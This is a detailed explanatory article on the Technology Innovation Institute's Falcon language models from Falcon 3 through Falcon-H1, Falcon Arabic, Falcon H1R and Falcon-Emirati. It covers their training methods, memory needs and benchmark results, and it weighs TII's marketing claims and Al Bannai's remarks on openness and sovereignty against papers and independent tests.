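TII made the 10B model by duplicating the layers it considered redundant in the 28-layer 7B model, presumably because copying a layer that changes its input little disturbs the model least. It then trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens so that the copies could develop different functions. This added about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Training a 10B model from scratch on all 16 trillion tokens would have taken 9.6 × 10²³, so even counting the computing used to train the 7B model, TII saved about a quarter.

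TII made the 1B and 3B models by pruning a larger model, which removes the parts that contribute least, and then using distillation, which trains the smaller model to imitate a larger one. The small model learns more from each example this way because the larger model supplies a probability for every possible next token, while ordinary training text shows only the token that came next. TII needed fewer than 100 billion tokens for this, under 1 percent of the training tokens used for the 7B model.

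TII also trained Falcon Mamba on about 2 trillion more tokens. Middle East AI News reported in *TII launches world's most powerful SLMs under 13B parameters* that this had improved the model's reasoning and maths.

### Running it on a laptop

TII published quantized versions of Falcon 3, which store each parameter in fewer bits. The most extreme versions use about 1.58 bits per parameter, enough to represent the three values −1, 0 and 1. The sizes below are calculated from the parameter counts in the models' names. The actual files are somewhat larger, partly because some parts of a model usually stay at higher precision.

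| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 1.58 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Falcon3-3B | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Falcon3-7B | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Falcon3-10B | 20 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB | 2 GB |

Even the largest Falcon 3 model fits on an ordinary laptop when its weights are stored at four bits each. Falcon 3 accepts texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, four times Falcon 2's limit. A transformer has to store keys and values for each token, and Falcon 3 saves memory by having attention heads share them. In Falcon3-7B, 12 heads share 4 sets of keys and values, which cuts that memory to a third.

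Al Bannai said the release was meant to keep such tools "accessible to everyone, everywhere", which he connected with "global equity and inclusive innovation". Falcon 3's hardware requirements made it more accessible than any earlier Falcon, but it supported fewer languages than Falcon 2, which was trained on text in eleven. Falcon 3 supported English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, but not Arabic, the official language of the United Arab Emirates, which funded it.

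### Falcon 3's results

TII said in its press release that Falcon 3 held "the number one position" on Hugging Face's leaderboard, then explained that it had beaten open models of similar size. The 10B model led those with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The Stack's *Abu Dhabi ships Falcon 3 AI* reported, based on TII's own chart, that the 7B model was about level with Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

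The model card for the 10B base model, copied in Hugging Face's *Falcon3 10B Base archive*, compares it with three rivals, and the results are more mixed. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, Falcon scores 59.7 and the best rival 54.3. But it comes last of the four, 2 to 4 points behind the best rival, on PIQA, which tests common sense about the physical world, and on two sets of science questions, SciQ and OpenBookQA. Hugging Face's ranking includes BIG-Bench Hard but not the other three tests.

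TII had concentrated on science, maths and code, and there is a hint that this weakened the model in other areas. *Competitive Audio-Language Models with Data-Efficient Single-Stage Training on Public Data* (Kumar, Saraf and colleagues, 2025) describes an audio version of the 7B model built at TII. The team started from an internal version trained on less code and maths, because it worked better than the released one.

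TII also wrote in the model card that a technical report was "coming soon", but does not appear to have published one. This leaves Falcon 3 less well documented than Falcon 2 or Falcon Mamba.

### Images, video and sound

At the December launch, TII promised that versions for images, video and voice would follow in early January. It announced them on 8 January 2025, and Al Bannai said they would keep Falcon "at the forefront of innovation". All of them produce only text, according to TII's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Expands Falcon 3 with Multimodal Capabilities* (2025). The voice version can therefore process a spoken question but, unlike GPT-4o, cannot produce a spoken answer. TII had not released the larger model that Al Bannai had described to TIME.

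TII said anyone could download the new versions from Hugging Face, but this is doubtful. The Falcon3 collection on Hugging Face held 40 items in December 2024, before the announcement, and still held 40 in July 2026, when Hugging Face described them as language models. TII may have posted the weights elsewhere.

The audio models existed in at least three of the four sizes. Kumar and colleagues describe versions with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, built much like the Falcon 2 vision model but with an encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. The encoder turns each second of sound into 50 lists of numbers, which the model merges into 25. On MMAU, a test of understanding speech, music and other sounds, the 7B version scores 64.14, just behind the best open-weight model's 64.36. The 7B version was trained on under 30,000 hours of audio, while the leading model builds on one trained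 on more than 500,000. Humans score about 82 on a smaller version of the test.

Kumar and colleagues call their design easy to reproduce, and they used public audio data. But outsiders can't reproduce the 7B model exactly without the internal Falcon model it started from.

The image version also needs far more memory than most laptops have, despite the promise of AI on a laptop. TII's product page, *Falcon 3*, advertises "low memory consumption (30.23GB)", which is nearly all the memory of a 32 GB laptop.

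### The keynote after DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best on reasoning tests. Reports of its low training cost caused technology shares to fall sharply a week later. Al Khawaldeh (2025) reported in *What DeepSeek did is what Toyota did to the automotive industry* that the model was still a main topic when the AI Everything summit opened in Abu Dhabi on 4 February.

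R1 was the best evidence yet for Al Bannai's view that countries could have a serious open alternative to the large American companies, but it also weakened Falcon's claim to be that alternative. R1 was far stronger than Falcon 3, and DeepSeek had released it under the MIT licence, which has no acceptable use policy. With 671 billion parameters, R1 was much too big for a laptop, so small models like Falcon 3 still had a use, but DeepSeek had also released small distilled models.

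Some of the praise for Falcon that day was mistaken. Anna Gressel, an American lawyer, said ATRC had released a Falcon based on a "mixture of experts", one of R1's efficiency techniques, at least six months earlier. Such a model processes each token with only some of its parameters, which neither Falcon 2 nor Falcon Mamba does.

The UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said R1 mattered because it was open source, but he wondered whether DeepSeek was only trying to win market share. He said the test would be whether DeepSeek released its later models openly too. TII had a good record by that standard, since it released new model weights in May, August and December 2024.

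Australia banned DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government devices on security grounds. In November, Al Bannai had raised the same worry about sending data to a foreign company, which in this case was the maker of an open model.

In the part of his keynote that GITEX (2025) published, Al Bannai said that "the Age of Intelligence is just beginning" and called open source "one of many aspects encouraging collaboration and empowering all to harness AI capabilities". He did not mention DeepSeek or control. His claim about open source was much milder than in November, when he had presented open and closed models as a choice about who would control a technology that everyone would depend on. However, a sentence from an opening speech is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. The same day, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a panel that "unregulated digital technologies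 can cause severe harm", and that even experts do not understand how these models work.

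## Falcon Arabic, Falcon-H1 and the turn to sovereignty, May 2025 to late 2026

On 21 May 2025 Al Bannai announced two releases in a keynote at Make it in the Emirates, an industry event in Abu Dhabi. Falcon Arabic was the first Falcon model built for the UAE's official language. Falcon-H1 was a family of six models that combine a transformer with Mamba.

Al Bannai said he was proud that Falcon finally supported Arabic, and prouder still that the UAE had built what he called the Arab world's "best-performing large language model". AFP's *UAE unveils new Arabic-language AI model* (2025) reported the remark and noted that the UAE and the United States had signed an AI agreement the week before, during Donald Trump's visit. In TII's press release (2025), Al Bannai added that AI leadership today "is not about scale for the sake of scale" but about making powerful tools "useful, usable, and universal".

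The largest Falcon-H1 model has 34 billion parameters, about three times as many as the largest Falcon 2 or Falcon 3 model. It is less than a fifth the size of Falcon 180B, but TII's models were growing again when Al Bannai said this.

### How TII taught Falcon 3 Arabic

Falcon3-7B was a poor starting point for Arabic. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, had no support for Arabic and broke the average Arabic word into 4.54 pieces. More pieces mean slower answers and less room for text. Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*, describe how they adapted the model:

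1. They added 32,768 Arabic tokens to the existing 131,072, which cut the average word to 2.17 tokens. Llama 3.1 needs 2.43 and Qwen2.5 needs 2.55.
2. They gave each new token a list of numbers to represent its meaning. Random numbers could have disrupted the model, so they used a bilingual dictionary to find related tokens it already knew and averaged theirs.
3. They trained the model on another 566 billion tokens, about 40 percent of them Arabic.
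4. They trained it for conversation on 4.3 million examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers.

The third step was the hardest. The model's prediction error jumped sharply when the team started with 30 percent Arabic text, and it still jumped at 10 percent. So they began with about 30 billion tokens of other text to let the model adjust to its larger vocabulary, then raised the Arabic share to 45 percent. The whole run took 3.4 days and about 2.5 × 10²² operations, about 4 percent of the computation TII had used to train Falcon3-7B.

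TII said it had trained Falcon Arabic on native text, with no translations. That is true of the 566 billion tokens, but the conversation stage included Bactrian-X, a public collection with instructions machine-translated from English.

### Falcon Arabic's results

Boussaha and colleagues give these averages over seven Arabic tests:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 36.5 | 42.3 |
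| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1 | 59.8 |
| Command R7B Arabic | – | 67.1 |
| Falcon Arabic | 62.6 | 68.3 |

Falcon Arabic scores far higher than Falcon3-7B but only slightly higher than its best rivals. That lead looked much bigger in May, because TII listed the base version of Qwen2.5-7B at only 41.97 in its launch table. The later paper raised that score by 19 points, which cut Falcon Arabic's lead from more than 20 points to 1.4.

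TII also told the press that Falcon Arabic matched models up to 10 times its size. In the launch table, it scored 62.57, just ahead of the 61.74 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model about four and a half times its size. Boussaha and colleagues claim only that it beats models twice its size, but their tables include no models with 14 billion parameters or more.

Al Bannai's claim to the best model in the Arab world depended on TII's own testing. According to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*, Falcon Arabic wasn't yet on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, the public ranking that uses these tests, and nobody outside TII could download it. Even a leaderboard ranking would not have been fully independent, because three of the people who built Falcon Arabic, including Hakim Hacid, also co-authored the leaderboard's second version. Others can rerun the tests, however,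 and Qwen's base model beats Falcon's on AlGhafa, a test that TII staff helped write.

Training on Arabic also weakened the model's English. The chat version averages 42.2 on twelve English tests, down from 53.1 for Falcon 3, and its score on a set of competition maths problems fell from 40.9 to 12.3. Boussaha and colleagues call the decline slight, which is more accurate for the base version, whose average fell by 5.5 points.

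### How Falcon-H1 combines two designs

A transformer can look up exact details but needs more memory as a text gets longer, while Mamba's memory stays the same size but can lose details. Falcon-H1 uses both in every block, the unit that a language model repeats many times over. Some hybrid models alternate layers of attention, the transformer's look-up mechanism, with layers of Mamba. In Falcon-H1 they work side by side, as TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) explains:

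1. The block passes the same input, x, to its attention heads and its Mamba heads.
2. The attention heads retrieve details from earlier tokens, while the Mamba heads update and read their running summary.
3. The block joins the two results end to end and multiplies them by a matrix of trained numbers, W.

In symbols, the output is W[attention(x), Mamba(x)]. Training sets W, so the model learns how to mix exact look-ups with the running summary.

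Good evidence supported this combination. Waleffe and colleagues, whose pure Mamba models struggled to find numbers in a phone book, also trained a hybrid with a few attention layers. The hybrid found the numbers about as reliably as their transformer.

The memory saving comes from using less attention. Suppose a hybrid had the dimensions of Llama 3 8B but kept two sets of keys and values in each layer instead of eight. For a text of 262,144 tokens, it would need 8 GiB to store them instead of 32, plus a small fixed amount for Mamba. Its memory use would still grow with the length of the text, unlike Falcon Mamba's, but only a quarter as fast.

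TII later measured the benefit on Falcon H1R, a reasoning model built on the 7B Falcon-H1. *Introducing Falcon H1R 7B* reports that the model generates about 1,500 tokens a second per GPU when producing 64 long answers at once, nearly double the speed of Qwen3 8B. The design helps servers most, because a server stores keys and values for every conversation it is handling. It would make much less difference to a single short chat on a laptop, where the weights take up most of the memory.

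### Everyday devices and models twice the size

*Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters, plus a second 1.5-billion-parameter version, "Deep", with more layers. The models support 18 languages and texts of up to 256,000 tokens, eight times Falcon 3's limit.

TII wrote in its press release that Falcon-H1 beat comparable Meta and Alibaba models with 30 to 70 billion parameters, "enabling real-world AI on everyday devices". This conflates the strength of the 34B model with the portability of the small ones. The table shows the memory each size needs for its weights and a rough upper limit on its speed on a laptop that can read 100 GB from memory each second. Speed is limited this way because producing a token requires reading all the weights once.

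| Falcon-H1 size | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Most tokens per second at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1 GB | 0.25 GB | 400 |
| 1.5B | 3 GB | 0.75 GB | 133 |
| 3B | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | 67 |
| 7B | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 29 |
| 34B | 68 GB | 17 GB | 6 |

The claim about everyday devices is therefore sound for models up to 7B, and the smallest would fit on almost any phone. The 34B model would at best generate text about as fast as people read, even on a laptop with enough memory to run it.

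TII also said that each Falcon-H1 model "surpasses other models that are twice its size". Zuo and colleagues are more careful, writing that the 34B model "matches or outperforms" Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, and that the 1.5B-Deep model "rivals" leading models of 7 to 10 billion parameters. They compare the smallest model with typical 7B models from 2024.

Those comparisons are impressive but partly reflect the age of the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B also dated from 2024, and small models from many developers had improved since then. Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba released a few weeks before Falcon-H1, is a better test of the design. Zuo and colleagues include this slightly smaller model among those that Falcon-H1-34B matches or beats.

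### Two more models in January 2026

TII released Falcon-H1 Arabic on 5 January 2026 in sizes of 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. It uses the hybrid design, and TII trained it on about 300 billion tokens of Arabic, English and other text. On the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard's tests, the three sizes score about 62, 71.7 and 75.36 percent. The 7B model scores 3.4 points higher than the chat version of Falcon Arabic, and the 34B model beats Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

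Moving from 7 to 34 billion parameters added less than four points, and on some tests it added nothing. Both models score close to 80 percent on a test of Arab culture. On dialects, the 34B model scores around 53 percent, slightly below the 7B model. An organisation that wants a chatbot for everyday spoken Arabic would have little reason to pay for the larger model.

Khaleej Times' *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size* reported that the model could handle up to 192,000 words "without losing track of context", but TII warned that performance may degrade at extreme lengths. The word count also seems to assume English. At Falcon Arabic's rate of 2.17 tokens per word, 256,000 tokens would hold about 118,000 Arabic words.

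In Computer Weekly's *TII’s Falcon-H1 Arabic sets global standard for Arabic AI*, Al Bannai said the release reflected a commitment to making the UAE a hub for advanced technology and "responsible AI". He said models that meet the region's linguistic and cultural needs allow innovation that is "accessible, relevant and impactful". Hacid used the same three adjectives in an interview published as TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026), so the phrase may well have come from the press office. Hacid also said the results showed that TII could build "sovereign AI capabilities".

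In TII's press release for the launch of Falcon H1R that month, Al Bannai also said the model reflected the UAE's commitment to "open and responsible AI" and would support economic growth, research leadership and "long-term technological resilience". He had not mentioned safety in his launch statements for Falcon 3. He now spoke of responsible AI at two launches in a month, but did not explain in either statement what it involves.

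Falcon H1R writes out its reasoning before it answers. TII first trained it on worked solutions in maths, coding and science, some as long as 48,000 tokens, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct reasoning. Users can also run it on the same problem many times in parallel. A method called DeepConf drops the attempts in which the model assigns low probabilities to its own tokens and combines the answers from the rest.

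### Falcon-Emirati and the freedom to set priorities

On 7 October 2026 TII announced Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the dialect spoken in the UAE. The researchers built it by further training Falcon-H1 Arabic on Emirati material, texts about the country's culture and heritage, and synthetic data. Hacid later told the state news agency that earlier models could recognise Emirati words but did not necessarily understand what a speaker meant by them.

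Al Bannai made his clearest statement on national control at the time of the launch. In remarks that Al Bayan published in Arabic, he said that owning these capabilities in the UAE "gives us real freedom" to keep developing them, set the country's own priorities and turn its ambitions into practical solutions. He also called Arabic an essential part of the future the country is building. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, was the one who used the word "sovereign", but Al Bannai was describing the same idea.

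At the open-source summit in November 2024, he wanted countries, companies and individuals to decide who controls AI, and he saw open models as the way to give them that choice. By October 2026 his argument had changed, and he was describing the UAE's own freedom, which came from owning its models. This doesn't contradict his earlier case for openness, but it doesn't depend on openness either, because a country that has built a model can keep changing it whether or not it releases the weights.

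TII has the staff, data and weights to make another version without asking a foreign developer. It depends much more on foreign suppliers for hardware. Boussaha and colleagues trained Falcon Arabic on 32 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips, whose export the US government controls. Al Bayan reported that by November 2026 TII also had a joint research laboratory with Nvidia. The UAE can therefore decide what its models should do, but the US could still limit how many it can train.

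TII reported that Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83 percent on Alyah, a test of everyday expressions, figures of speech, heritage and poetry in the Emirati dialect, beating every open model in the comparison. But TII's *Alyah* shows that the institute's own team created the test, and TII announced no comparison with closed models. The score is reasonable evidence that the extra training worked, but weaker evidence that an Emirati would prefer the model to a leading commercial chatbot.

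In its launch announcement, TII said people could use Falcon-Emirati through its chat website, Falcon Chat, but did not mention a download, so it is unclear whether anyone can download the model. TII could still publish the weights, and Hacid said in November that sharing models with researchers builds trust. Without a download, a hospital using the dialect model would have to send patients' words to TII, the arrangement Al Bannai had warned against when he promoted open models.

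It is also unclear whether Falcon-H1 Arabic can be downloaded. TII's product page calls it a "leading global open-source AI model", but Khaleej Times directed developers to the chat site. The list of TII collections beside *Falcon Perception* on Hugging Face includes Falcon-Arabic, Falcon-H1 and Falcon-H1R, but not Falcon-H1 Arabic, though TII may have posted the models outside a collection. The general Falcon-H1 models are available to download.

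TII isn't the only Abu Dhabi institute working on Arabic. On 24 October, *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported the launch of Jais 3, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the company Inception42. The Jais platform can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries. In December 2025, the university had released K2 V2, a 70-billion-parameter general reasoning model. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R* noted that K2 V2, unlike Falcon, came with its training data and code.

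### Downloads and standing in late 2026

TII said in May 2025 that people had downloaded Falcon models more than 55 million times, up from 45 million in August 2024, when it launched Falcon Mamba. About four-fifths of the downloads therefore came before Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1 existed. TII gave no newer total when it launched Falcon H1R or Falcon-Emirati.

Downloads are also a loose measure of use, because one developer may download the same model many times and a company may serve thousands of people from a single download. TII did name one practical project, AgriLLM, a system for advising farmers that it developed with the Gates Foundation.

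Independent tests say more about quality. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested Falcon H1R after its release. Opper's *Falcon-H1R-7B* lists its results, which are mostly close to TII's:

| Test | TII's score | Artificial Analysis's score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 83.1 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 61.3 | 66 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 72.1 | 73 |
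| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.4 | 54 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.1 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (multi-step computer tasks) | 5.0 | 2 |

Al Bannai's phrase "world-class reasoning" fairly describes the maths score, especially for a model with 7 billion parameters, but not the results on computer tasks, which the model almost always fails. It also scores only 11 percent on reasoning over long texts, where the hybrid design is supposed to help most.

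Artificial Analysis combines such tests in its Intelligence Index, where Falcon H1R scored 16 at its release. TII called this strong for a model with fewer than 12 billion parameters and pointed out that the index had recently given more weight to tasks in which a model acts as an agent and uses tools, and less to maths. By September 2026 Opper ranked the model 351st of 524, in the bottom third, with a score of 7.8 on a different version of the index that isn't comparable with the earlier score.

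The best open-weight models were far ahead by then. Willison (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index. The versions may again differ, and Falcon H1R is only about a quarter of that model's size, but neither is likely to explain most of the gap. Qwen 3.8 27B is also smaller than the largest Falcon-H1, and it came within a point of two Chinese open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Al Bannai was right that a model doesn't have to be huge to lead, but by late 2026 the best example came from Alibaba.
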